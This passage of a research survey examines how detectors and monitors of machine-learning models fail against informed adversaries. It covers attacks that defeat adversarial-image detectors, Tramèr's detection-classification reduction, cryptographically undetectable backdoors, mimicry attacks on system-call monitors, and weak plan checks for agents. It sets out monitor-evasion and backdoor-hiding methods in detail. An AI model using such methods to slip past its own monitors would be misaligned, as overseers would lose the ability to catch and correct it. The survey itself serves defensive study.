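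Photographs have no such advantage. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) tested feature squeezing on ImageNet with changes of up to 0.1 per value and a false-positive rate of 10%. Feature squeezing caught 67% of one standard attack and 2% of another when the attacks ignored it. When the attacks included a term for the detector, it caught 0.2% of the first and none of the second, so it flagged these adversarial images less often than real photographs.

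### A face recogniser compared with a re-weighted copy

AmI ("Attacks meet Interpretability") was a 2018 detector for face recognition. It found the neurons in a network that respond to features people can name, such as eyes and noses, then made a second network with the same weights but with those neurons amplified and others damped. An input passed only if both networks identified the same person. If the first network had relied on something other than facial features, the second should give a different answer.

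*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) concludes that AmI, a detector that checks whether two networks agree, is not robust. Carlini picked a wrong identity at random, made a high-confidence adversarial image using only the original network, and checked whether the second network agreed. If it didn't, he tried again. The attack always succeeded eventually, with a median of 25 attempts and no pixel changing by more than 0.01. The detector caught 0% of the final images and flagged 9.9% of harmless ones.

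Carlini describes the attack as oblivious to the defence, but only the search for each image was oblivious. Choosing which image to keep required knowing whether the detector would accept it. If every attempt has the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts implies a chance of about 2.7% per attempt, so an attacker with one try and no feedback would usually be caught. The result still counts heavily against AmI, because an informed attacker with a copy of the detector can make 25 attempts in private, and Carlini expected that an attack designed for AmI would need far fewer.

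In 2023 three researchers defended the method. Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, pointed to a setting called β, which controls how strongly the second network amplifies the chosen neurons. It multiplies each one's activation by

2.15 − exp(−z/β),

where z is how far the activation lies above the minimum, in standard deviations. For z = 3, the default β of 60 gives a boost of about 20%, and a β of 5 gives about 60%. With β at 5, AmI flagged every image that had evaded it at 60.

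This reply did not involve an informed attacker. The images came from an attack on the original network and counted as evasions because they passed at the old setting, but nobody searched for images that would pass at the new one. Ma and colleagues also found that the default setting gave much lower detection rates than AmI's designers had published, for example 19% instead of 97% on one attack. They could match the published rates only by choosing β separately for each attack, which a defender can't do without knowing which attack is coming.

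A later paper by two of the three, *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025), reports results for the new setting. Ma and Ye had only three evading images to retest, but they also ran the detector on thousands of images from failed attacks, in which the original network still recognised the right person. With β at 5, AmI flagged 4,948 of 5,385 such images, or 92%. The second network was now so distorted that it disagreed with the first about nearly everyone, which is why the monitor flags both attacks and harmless faces. The verdicts also changed with the operating system and the software library, which suggests that many of them were borderline to begin with.

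### Wasted distortion

Informed attackers usually minimise ℓ(x) + λg(x), where λ sets the balance between getting the wrong label and keeping the detector's score low. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) identified a weakness in this approach, which they call perturbation waste, in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. The search uses its limited distortion to meet one condition by more than necessary while the other still fails.

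Take an image with two pixels, and let u and v be the changes to them. Suppose the classifier gives the wrong label once u reaches 3, the detector raises an alarm when u − v is above 0, and the attacker can move a total distance of 5. A change of (3.3, 3.5) meets every condition. The usual approach minimises

(3 − u) + λ(u − v), subject to u² + v² ≤ 25.

With λ = 0.2, the best point is (4.85, 1.21). The label is wrong by a wide margin, but the detector raises an alarm. With λ = 0.8, the best point is (1.21, 4.85), which the detector accepts easily, but the label is still right. Only values of λ between 0.50 and 0.57 produce a wrong label without raising an alarm. Someone who tried only 0.2 and 0.8 might wrongly conclude that no point meets both conditions. With real networks, the range is unknown and can shift during the search, so there may be no single value that works throughout.

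Bryniarski and colleagues dropped λ. Their selective attack works only on the label while the label is right, and otherwise only on the detector's score. In the example, with steps of length 1, it moves right to (3, 0), where the label changes. It then moves up and to the left to lower the detector's score, but this takes u below 3 and changes the label back. It continues to zigzag like this and succeeds on the twelfth step, at (3.46, 3.54).

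The orthogonal attack avoids most of the zigzag by removing from each step the part that would affect the other goal. When working on the label, it moves against

∇ℓ − (∇ℓ·∇g / ‖∇g‖²) ∇g,

where ∇ℓ and ∇g are the directions in which the two scores rise fastest. In the example this turns a step to the right into a diagonal step up and to the right, along which u − v stays at 0. The attack succeeds on the fifth step.

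Bryniarski and colleagues tried both attacks on four published detectors that nobody had yet broken. Two of them test for agreement in some form:

The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier f with a second classifier h, which has the same structure plus a layer that applies a wavelet transform (a way of splitting an image into coarse and fine detail). For an image x, it computes f(x) − h(x) for every label and raises an alarm when a score based on these differences is too high. Its designers expected adversarial images to lie near sharply curved parts of the boundary between labels, where a slightly different classifier would give a different answer.

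Dense-layer analysis trains a second network to recognise the activation patterns that adversarial images produce in the classifier's later layers. It assumes that an ordinary image's activations fit together in familiar ways. Another detector, NIC (for "network invariant checking"), similarly checks whether activations in consecutive layers form a pattern that ordinary inputs produce. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a review by Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), lists network invariants separately from consistency checks like feature squeezing. The result for dense-layer analysis is only indirect evidence about NIC, but it shows that an attacker can control activation patterns as well as labels.

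Of the other two detectors, the honeypot defence trains the classifier to have deliberate weak spots, small patterns of pixels that easily change the label. Attacks should tend to find these patterns, and the monitor flags an image whose activations point in nearly the same direction as those a planted pattern produces. The steganalysis detector adapts methods for finding messages hidden in pictures. It measures how the difference between two neighbouring pixels predicts the next difference along, because adversarial changes disturb that relationship.

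The table gives the share of attacks that both produced the attacker's chosen label and passed the detector. The attacks changed no pixel value by more than 0.01. The last column uses a threshold so strict that the detector flags half of all harmless images.

| Detector | Success in the original tests | Success at 5% false positives | Success at 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | 2% | 100% | 93% |
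| Dense-layer analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 44% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | at most 9% | 93% | 77% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 98.8% | 54% |

A monitor that flagged half of all images at random would miss half the attacks, so at that setting steganalysis did slightly worse than chance and honeypots did far worse. Dense-layer analysis did slightly better than chance. With the more common limit of 0.031, the attack had a 100% success rate against all four at 5% false positives. The steganalysis result comes from a rebuilt version that replaced the original decision rule with a small neural network. It shows that the measured features can be faked, but it is weaker evidence about the complete detector.

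The orthogonal method is not always better. Against dense-layer analysis, it succeeded only 37% of the time at the lower limit, and the 83% success rate came from the selective attack. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method to new defences without considering how those defences work.

### Copying the scores of a real image

By 2020 most designers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Florian Tramèr and three colleagues, re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and largely bypassed all of them. Five of the thirteen were detectors or included one.

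*The Odds are Odd* (2019) compares an image with noisy copies of itself. Let y be the label the classifier chooses, and call the gap between y's logit and the logit of another label i the lead of y over i. For every i, the condition is that

(lead on x) − (average lead on x plus random noise) ≤ a threshold for y and i.

Noise should barely affect the lead on an ordinary image, while on an adversarial one it should shrink.

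The lead can shrink because the image lies so close to the boundary that noise often changes its label, which happens with attacks that minimise distortion. It can also shrink because it was abnormally large to begin with, which happens with attacks that maximise the classifier's error. The designers had tested an adaptive attack that averaged over the noise. The attack made the wrong label more stable but didn't keep the lead from growing far too large, so the detector still caught most attempts.

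Tramèr and colleagues used a simpler goal. They took an ordinary image xₜ of a different class and searched for a change to x that reproduced its logits z(xₜ), by minimising

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖².

An attack that gives a picture of a cat the same logits as an ordinary picture of a dog makes the classifier label it a dog, with the confidence it would have for an ordinary dog picture. This attack lowered the detection rate from the 71% the detector's designers had reported to 17%, and to 10% for a version of the detector that used ten kinds of noise. When the attack also matched the logits on noisy copies, the rate fell to 0%, below the false-positive rate.

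Matching works against many detectors because it doesn't depend on the details of the check. If two images have the same activations at some layer, everything computed from that layer onward is also the same. Another of the thirteen defences used a classifier with random sampling, several networks, and a detector for unusual probabilities. For CIFAR-10 images, all these parts took their input from the middle layers of an ordinary network. Copying a real image's activations there fooled the classifier and the detector together every time.

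A detector for speech recognition tested agreement in a more literal way. It transcribed the first part of a recording on its own, then compared the result with the beginning of the transcript of the whole. For a recording x and its first k samples x₁…ₖ, the condition is that

transcript(x₁…ₖ) ≈ the beginning of transcript(x).

An attacker who wants the system to hear a particular sentence can pass this check by making the first part of the recording produce the first part of the sentence. The designers had tried nearly the same attack, but it sometimes failed even with no limit on distortion. Tramèr and colleagues took that as a sign that the test was faulty, because any attack should succeed with enough added noise. Their version always succeeded, even when the detector chose the cutoff at random. The median distortion rose from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 sound levels.

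During the speech attack's search, the transcript of the whole recording keeps changing and is often wrong. If the attacker pushes the first part to agree with the current transcript, the two goals can conflict. Because the attacker already knows the target sentence, pushing both transcripts toward it avoids this. The same applies to other agreement checks.

### Two conditions that seemed to conflict

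The detector in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* was designed to stop attackers from simply making the wrong label more stable. It combines two conditions that ordinary images meet:

1. Random noise barely changes the classifier's output: ‖f(x) − f(x + noise)‖₁ ≤ τ₁.
2. A deliberate attack on the image changes its label within a small number of steps: K(x) ≤ τ₂.

The second condition is that an image should be easy to attack. Small changes can fool a classifier on almost any ordinary image, so one that resists them is suspicious. An attacker can make a wrong label survive noise by pushing the image far past the decision boundary, but this also makes the image hard to attack again. Yu and colleagues concluded that attackers could not meet both conditions at once. In their own ImageNet tests against informed attackers, the detector caught at least 49% of attacks at a false-positive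 rate of 20%, while feature squeezing caught almost none.

The two conditions are logically compatible, since ordinary images meet both. Noise moves an image in a random direction, so it moves the image very little in the particular direction an attack would choose. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each value moves the image a total distance of about 39, but only about 0.1 along any one direction chosen in advance. If the boundary lies 0.5 away in one direction and much further away in most others, noise will almost never push the image across it, but an attack easily can. An adversarial image can be in the same position.

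Tramèr and colleagues found such images by moving along a line. They started with an ordinary image x and a high-confidence adversarial version x′, and considered the mixtures

x_α = αx′ + (1 − α)x, for α between 0 and 1.

Near x the label is still right. Just past the boundary it is wrong, but noise often changes it back, so the first condition fails. Close to x′ the label survives noise but takes too many steps to change, so the second condition fails. Between these two regions there is often a stretch where the label is wrong and both conditions hold.

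They first tried 1,000 values of α. This was slow because the detector runs its own attack on every image it checks, and the search sometimes missed the range of α that worked when that range was too narrow. A binary search worked better. If only the second condition failed, the search moved back toward x, and if only the first failed, it moved toward x′. If both failed, it started again with a new x′. This reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the attacks.

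Yu and colleagues had missed this partly because their attack tried to do everything at once. Its loss had four terms:

L = λL₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄.

The first term rewarded the wrong label and the second rewarded stability under noise. The other two rewarded images whose label would change after one step of an attack, as a substitute for the number of steps needed to change it, which has no usable gradient. Only the first term had an adjustable weight, and Yu and colleagues set it high enough to dominate. During the search, the second term returned to its starting level while the third stayed too high. Yu and colleagues took this as evidence that the conditions conflict, but a poor choice of λ could equally have caused it, as in the two-pixel example.

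Their results fit that explanation. With small steps, the noise condition caught 59% of one attack and a version of the second condition caught 21%. With steps ten times larger, the figures were 7% and 72%. The small steps may have left images too close to the boundary and the large steps may have carried them too far past it, with the successful images in between. At the time, the results looked like a tradeoff that no attacker could escape.

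Yu and colleagues' attack code also had a flaw. The standard attack under an L-infinity limit uses only the sign of each gradient value, so every step has the same size. Their code used the raw gradient, which almost vanishes when the classifier is confident, as in the first attack on dropout. Tramèr and colleagues looked for a fault like this because two attacks had succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time, when they normally perform within a few percentage points of each other.

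The detector used the same raw gradients to count steps. An image that the model classified confidently could need many steps because its gradients were tiny, even if the boundary was close, so K(x) was a poor measure of distance. Yu and colleagues said they left out the sign on purpose. Tramèr and colleagues thought the defence would probably have been stronger with it, but did not test that version. Even as built, the detector took about five seconds to check an ordinary image.

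### When the scores are hard to copy

An attacker can copy a real image's logits only if small changes to the input move the network's logits a long way. Tramèr and colleagues note that such copying is much harder with adversarially trained networks, which learn from attacks generated against them throughout training. They left open whether *The Odds are Odd* would work better with such a network.

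One of the thirteen defences did use adversarially trained networks, with a separate detector for each label. In one version, an ordinary classifier chose a label and the detector for that label had to agree. In the other, the detectors chose the label themselves. At a false-positive rate of 5%, an improved attack cut accuracy under attack from 30% to 11% in the first version and from 55% to 37% in the second. Doubling the number of steps and restarting the search ten times lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point.

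These detectors kept more of their effectiveness under informed attack than any of the other four, but the comparison between classifier and detector was probably not the reason. The version that relied on this comparison did worse, since an attacker could fool the ordinary classifier with little distortion and use the remainder against one detector. Even the better version's 37% was lower than the accuracy of a single adversarially trained classifier with no detector.

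## Is detecting an informed adversary easier in theory than resisting one?

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that, if computing time doesn't matter, rejecting an altered image is easier than labelling it correctly by at most a factor of two in distortion. Any detector that copes with changes up to a distance e can be turned into a classifier that copes with changes up to e/2.

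### The reduction

Let x be an ordinary image with true label y, and let d be a distance between images. A classifier f always gives a label, while a detector h either gives a label or rejects the image. (So h is the whole defended system, not just the part that raises alarms.) Tramèr scores both by the share of ordinary images on which an attacker can win:

robust risk of f at e = the share of images x for which some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ e has f(x̂) ≠ y

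robust risk of h with rejection at e = the share of images x for which h(x) ≠ y, or some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ e gets a wrong label from h

The detector may reject altered images, but it has to accept the original and label it correctly. Without that requirement, a detector that rejected everything would have a perfect score.

Suppose h has a robust risk of β at distance e. Tramèr's classifier f then has a robust risk of at most β at distance e/2, and makes no more mistakes on ordinary images than h does. Given an image x̂ that may or may not be altered, f works like this:

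1. Run h on x̂. If h gives a label, output it.
2. If h rejects x̂, search for an image x′ with d(x̂, x′) ≤ e/2 that h accepts, and output h's label for x′.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

To see why this works, take an ordinary image x on which h is robust at e, and let an attacker move it to some x̂ no more than e/2 away. If h accepts x̂, its label is right, because x̂ is within e of x. If h rejects x̂, the search in step 2 must find something, since x itself is within e/2 of x̂ and h accepts x. The search may find some other image x′ instead, but by the triangle inequality

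d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ e/2 + e/2 = e.

So x′ is also within e of x, and any label that h gives x′ is correct. The classifier therefore succeeds on every image where the detector did.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111 over a line that sometimes flips bits. If one or two bits of 000 flip, the receiver gets a word like 001 or 011, which is neither codeword, and knows there was an error. If all three flip, the receiver gets 111 and can't detect the error. The code therefore detects up to two errors. To correct errors, the receiver picks the nearest codeword, which turns 001 back into 000 but turns 011 into 111, so the code can correct only one error.

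In this analogy, the codewords 000 and 111 stand for ordinary images. The detector accepts only these two words, which makes it robust at distance 2. Given 001, Tramèr's classifier searches the words one flip away (101, 011 and 000). The detector accepts only 000 among them, so the classifier outputs the label of 000.

Conversely, Tramèr turns a classifier f that is robust at e/2 into a detector that is robust at e. Given an input x̂, the detector searches for an image within e/2 of x̂ that f labels differently from x̂, and rejects x̂ if there is one. It accepts an ordinary image x where f is robust, because the search finds nothing. If an attacker moves x by up to e to produce x̂, the point halfway between x and x̂ is within e/2 of both. Since f is robust at x, it labels that halfway point correctly. If f labels x̂ wrongly, the detector therefore rejects x̂.

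Unlike the other direction, this one can lower accuracy on ordinary images. The new detector accepts and correctly labels only the ordinary images on which f was robust, so a classifier with 95% ordinary accuracy and 75% robust accuracy could yield a detector that fails on a quarter of ordinary images. Tramèr states the converse for any metric, but the proof needs the halfway point to exist, as it does for L2 and L-infinity.

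### A yardstick for published detectors

Tramèr's example is a hypothetical detector for CIFAR-10 that either rejects or correctly classifies 90% of images when the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or eight steps of brightness. The theorem implies that this detector yields a classifier that is 90% accurate under changes of up to 4/255. The best classifier trained without outside data reached about 79% at that distance. Believing the detector's figure would therefore mean believing that its designers had also made a major, unreported advance in robust classification.

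Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers well beyond the state of the art. Where a paper reported only error rates, he added up the false-positive rate, the miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error, and subtracted the total from 100%. That can count the same image twice, so it probably understates what the detectors' designers had claimed. Six of the 14 have already come up here:

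| Detector | Images | Distance e | Robust accuracy its tests implied at e | Best classifier at e/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra label (Grosse and colleagues) | MNIST | L-infinity, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Density and dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
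| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L-infinity, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Noise plus ease of attack (Yu and colleagues) | ImageNet | L-infinity, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, which explains much of the excess. But one MNIST detector had apparently withstood adaptive attacks with an L2 distortion of up to 8.9. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could replace the original image with one of another digit.

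*The Odds are Odd* is one of the two detectors that passed the test, but an informed attack still cut its detection rate to zero. The comparison can identify implausible results but can't confirm that plausible ones are correct.

The benchmark changes as classifiers improve. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported a record 74.97% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under changes of up to 8/255, and 95.76% on unaltered images. The same network's accuracy at 4/255 must lie between those figures, so 90% at that distance may now be achievable. If the attacks in that test were close to the worst possible, the converse theorem yields a slow detector that handles changes of up to 16/255 on about 75% of images.

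Certified defences come with a proof for each image that no change within the limit can succeed, so weak attacks can't inflate their figures. The factor of two appears almost exactly in Tramèr's comparison of a certified classifier that reached 39% at 4/255 with a certified detector that reached 37% at 8/255.

### What the reduction leaves out

The classifier in the reduction is too slow to run. At a radius of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine settings, so an exhaustive search would cover up to 9³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. A fast detector could therefore exist even where no fast classifier does. The classifier needs no more training data than the detector, because the reduction uses the trained detector unchanged.

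Tramèr argues that this is enough to make the comparison meaningful, since a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. Adversarially trained classifiers already get 100% of CIFAR-10's training images right under attack and fall short only on new images. Wu and colleagues' results partly support this. A smaller version of their network reached 57% accuracy under attack when trained only on the original images, and 74% when nine tenths of its training images came from a generative model. But generating those images takes computing power, and a larger network trained for longer did even better, so computing power can partly replace data. Neither result shows that more computation on each incoming image, which is where the reduction uses it, would help.

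The distance limit matters more for monitors of agents. An adversary who wants to steal a customer list doesn't have to stay within some distance of a harmless email, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two plans. Even for images, some attacks don't fit. One common attack adds a small patch to a picture, and its size is usually measured by the patch's area. If two copies of a picture have small patches in opposite corners, only a patch covering nearly the whole picture could turn one copy into the other. This violates the triangle inequality, so the proof doesn't apply to patch attacks measured this way.

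The reduction also assumes that the adversary can alter everything the detector examines. Suppose the monitor of the bill-paying agent can consult a register of suppliers that the adversary can't change. The theorem still holds if the classifier can consult the register too, but resisting the attack is then easy because the register contains the right account number. In that case, the theorem doesn't show that detection is hard.

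Finally, Tramèr's robust risk counts a dangerous image even if nobody could find it. Cryptography depends on the difference between a string existing and an attacker being able to find it. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature for a given message, although anyone can check it. If cameras signed their pictures, a detector that checked the signatures would reject every altered picture an attacker could make. But altered pictures with valid signatures may exist within the distance limit, and the detector would fail on them by Tramèr's definition.

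### Detection against mitigation

In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) drop the distance limit and consider only attackers with realistic computing power. In their setting, an honest trainer produces a model f and gives it to the attacker, who sends the defender any input. In defence by detection, the defender must flag the input whenever f gets it wrong. In defence by mitigation, the defender may work out its own answer and must flag the input only if that answer is wrong. Both defences may flag ordinary inputs only rarely, and both must hold against every such attacker, including one who knows the method.

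For classification, detection and mitigation are equivalent, and converting one into the other requires no cryptographic assumption and little extra data or computing time. A defender who can detect can mitigate by returning f's answer along with the flag. A defender who can mitigate can detect by computing its own answer and flagging the input if f's answer is different. This works because each input has only one right label, so if the answers differ and the defender's is right, f's is wrong.

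That second detector is an agreement check, like the ones that informed attackers defeated, but it succeeds because one of its two computations is assumed to be robust. Comparing two weak computations gives no guarantee, and a designer who has a robust one could just use its answer.

With text, the comparison fails even when both sides are honest. A prompt usually has many good answers, so two good models will rarely give the same one, and the check would flag nearly everything. Gluch and Goldwasser show how much this difference can matter by proving that there is a generative task on which mitigation works but detection is impossible. Their proof assumes three cryptographic tools: encryption that allows computing on data without decrypting it, short proofs that reveal nothing except that a statement is true, and signatures that nobody can forge. The detector fails even with far more data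 than was used to train f, while the attacker needs only a handful of samples.

The task's questions vary in difficulty, and a correct answer to a question at level k is itself a question at level k + √k or higher. A model f trained on K samples can answer questions up to roughly level K. The attacker asks f a question, then submits each answer as the next question, and after about √K rounds f reaches one it can't answer. Half of all ordinary questions are encrypted, which hides their level. The attacker encrypts its questions with a key it knows, so it can tell when f has failed, but the detector can't distinguish the hard question from an ordinary one. A mitigating defender draws about √K fresh samples, which is enough to answer the slightly harder question without learning whether it was an attack. If f was trained on a million samples, the defender would need roughly a thousand more.

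The theorem rules out a general argument that a monitor must be able to spot bad inputs if a better system could handle them safely. But the task it uses wouldn't come up in practice, and the theorem doesn't show that ordinary language tasks behave the same way.

A later version of Gluch and Goldwasser's paper, retitled *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, contains a simpler case in which both kinds of defence fail. Each ordinary input consists of a public encryption key, a visible bit and an encrypted copy of that bit. The true label is the encrypted bit, so a model can learn the task perfectly by reading the visible one. The attacker submits inputs in which the two bits are independent, so they differ half the time. The invariant, that the two bits match, is simple and publicly known. But if the encryption is secure, a defender without the secret key cannot test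 it, and so can neither flag the bad inputs nor label them better than by guessing.

### When the adversary supplies the model

So far the defender has trained the model honestly. If an adversary trains it, the adversary can plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that lets whoever holds a key change the output by slightly altering the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm could then sell applicants advice on which last digits of the requested amount guarantee approval.

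Their first theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography already depends on this assumption. The theorem shows that an adversary can backdoor any classifier so that no efficient tester who only submits inputs can tell it from the original. The altered classifier treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. It gives the adversary's chosen output if the signature is valid and behaves normally otherwise. The bank could test it on millions of applications without ever producing a valid signature by chance.

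A monitor with access to the classifier's code is in a better position, at least against the simple version of this construction. The code contains the public key used to check signatures, and Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it. An inspector who noticed the key could run the same check on each incoming application and stop the ones that pass, without needing the secret key that the adversary uses to make triggers.

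Their other main result removes this option for one type of network. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Newer encryption standards rest on similar assumptions. The network computes

h(x) = the sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)),

where training sets the weights wᵢ but the vectors gᵢ are random and stay fixed. The adversary picks a secret vector k and draws the gᵢ so that each ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign and so reverses the verdict. No efficient test can distinguish these vectors from properly random ones, even with all the weights and training data and the random numbers used in training.

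A monitor is also a classifier, so a probe or filter that a company buys could be backdoored in the same way. Publishing its design and weights, as Kerckhoffs' rule would allow, doesn't protect the buyer if the seller chose the random numbers. No efficient procedure can certify such a classifier as robust from its weights, because it couldn't tell a robust one from a backdoored one.

The construction covers only networks with a single hidden layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor would survive further training. Anyone who obtained an altered input and its original could find k by subtracting one from the other. The defender can average the classifier's output over noisy copies of each input, which neutralises small alterations without detecting them. But an adversary who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a larger alteration.

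### Detecting a backdoor when it is used

The bank has to judge a classifier without seeing an attack, whereas a monitor can examine the input that may be the attack. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this easier problem as a game. An attacker who knows the detection method chooses a function f and a distribution of inputs. A trigger x\* is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker produces a function f\* that differs from f at x\* and on at most a share ε of all inputs. The defender receives a full description of one function together with one input, and must tell whether the pair is f with a random input or f\* with its trigger.

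The trigger must be chosen at random because an attacker who knew x\* before choosing f could start with a function that already had a backdoor at that point and "insert" another by moving it elsewhere. The defender could not then tell the two cases apart.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of error is proportional to ε times the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions of the given kind can label in every possible way. The defender uses the suspect function to label a batch of random inputs, learns a new function from them, and compares the two functions at the suspect input. It repeats this with fresh batches and takes a majority vote. A batch of about 1/(5ε) inputs has at most a 20% chance of including one that the attacker changed, so most of the new functions are learned from batches with no altered inputs. With a VC dimension of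 100 and one altered input in a million, the proof's bound on the defender's error is about 0.15%.

This is also an agreement check. It works even against an attacker who fully understands it, because the comparison function is built from random inputs, which almost never trigger the backdoor. The defence runs in reasonable time whenever an efficient algorithm can learn that kind of function from examples.

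Assuming one-way functions and a strong form of program scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can detect the attacker's change noticeably better than a coin toss when the attacker may use any circuit of moderate size. The attacker's original function f gives random-looking answers determined by a secret key. The altered function f\* gives the same answers except at one input, x\*, where it gives the opposite answer, and the scrambling hides this exception. Even with the complete program, the input x\* and a public method of its own choosing, the defender can't tell whether the answer at x\* is the original one.

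Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a program. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that when an attacker can influence a model only through the labels of some of its training examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the attacker's training run and get a model that recognises triggers equally well. A trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker's training to install. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together. With a secret of cryptographic strength, neither did better than chance.

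This limit does not apply to an attacker who writes the weights directly or controls the randomness of training. The defender also needs labelled examples of triggers, and may have none until after the first attacks.

### Rarity that shows, and rarity that hides

Christiano and colleagues also found that detection takes far less work than learning for decision trees whose inputs are uniformly random. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about the bits of its input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The monitor only has to count the questions and raise an alarm if there are too many.

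Suppose a monitor checks decision trees with at most 1,000 leaves and raises an alarm when an input takes 20 or more questions. Each leaf that deep receives at most one input in 2²⁰, so ordinary inputs cause false alarms less than 0.1% of the time. Suppose also that the attacker may change the output on at most one input in 2⁴⁰. If the trigger takes a questions in the original tree and b in the backdoored one, then every input that gives the same answers to all those questions also gets a changed output. These make up at least one input in 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ, so a + b must be at least 40. Because the trigger is chosen at random, a is almost always below 20, which forces b above 20 and sets off the alarm. Knowing the rule doesn't help the attacker, because a backdoor that affects so few inputs must be deep in the tree.

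A similar check on logical formulas fails. These formulas combine input bits through "and" and "or" gates, and a monitor might flag any input that gives some gate an unusual combination of values. Christiano and colleagues describe a backdoored formula that differs from the original on exactly one input, although every gate in it receives every possible combination at least an eighth of the time. Written plainly, the same formula would contain a part that is true on only two possible inputs, which would be easy to spot. To hide that part, the attacker only has to rearrange the formula so that the trigger is a rare sequence of individually common events.

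## Does checking actions against a stated plan survive?

A rare sequence of individually common events had already defeated a working monitor in 2002. The monitor, pH, watched a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open a file, send data or start another program. During training, it stored the runs of six consecutive calls that the program normally made in a database. Afterward, it slowed the program down more and more as runs that weren't in the database accumulated. The database works like a plan that the program has to follow, although nobody wrote it.

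Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, worked out when a monitor of this kind fails. Let A be the set of call sequences that raise no alarm, and M the set of sequences that do what the attacker wants. An attacker who has taken control of the program can escape notice if and only if

A ∩ M ≠ ∅,

which means that at least one sequence belongs to both sets. They called the use of such a sequence a mimicry attack, because the program appears to behave normally while it does the harm. They assumed that the attacker knew how pH worked and could approximate its database by studying other machines with the same software.

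Both sets are large. M is large because the attacker can pad a harmful sequence with calls that do nothing, such as a request to open a file that doesn't exist. The monitors of the time recorded the call but not whether it succeeded. Nearly all also ignored what a call was applied to, so opening a harmless file looked the same as opening the password file. A is large because pH examined only six calls at a time and accepted long sequences that the real program could never have produced.

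Wagner and Soto tested pH on a file-transfer server after training it on two days of downloads. pH detected a published attack on the server, and a computer search showed that no amount of padding would hide it, because the attack needed three calls that the server never made in normal operation. Wagner and Soto then rewrote the attack without those calls. The new version no longer provided an interactive command line, but it still created a hidden administrator account. The search found a padded form of it with no unfamiliar runs of calls, so no threshold would have caught it. They confirmed this by checking the sequence against the database and did not build a working attack.

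pH made the attack harder, since the attacker had to do without a command line and the search took a few hours, but the harm was about the same. Some harm would have required no suspicious calls at all. Wagner and Soto give the example of a hijacked mail program that changes "is" to "isn't" in every third email from the company's chief executive.

The attacker in this case could not change pH's database. But when an AI agent writes its own plan, an attacker who influences the agent may be able to change both the plan and its actions.

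### A robot that writes its plan in words

Trinh, Akhtar and Azam tested this situation with their check on a robot's written plan, the one whose detection rate collapsed in the example with a million actions. They used DeepThinkVLA, a model with about 3 billion parameters that controls a simulated robot arm. The model receives a camera image and an instruction, such as to pick up the tomato sauce and put it in the basket. It writes a short plan, then outputs seven numbers that move the arm and gripper. Without an attack, it completes 93.0% of its tasks.

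The monitor gives each plan a score between 0 and 1, with low scores being suspicious:

s = 0.5 · object + 0.2 · direction + 0.15 · gripper + 0.15 · form.

The object part searches the plan for the names of 29 known objects and compares them with the instruction. The direction and gripper parts depend on words like "left" and "grasp", and the form part checks whether the plan is a proper sentence. If the threshold is 0.7, a plan that names the wrong object scores at most 0.5 and raises an alarm, but one that gets only the direction wrong can still score 0.8 and pass.

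Trinh and colleagues call this a plan–action check, but they define the score as agreement between the plan and the instruction, so it doesn't test whether the arm follows the plan. If the plan named the tomato sauce and the arm reached for the milk, the score could still be high.

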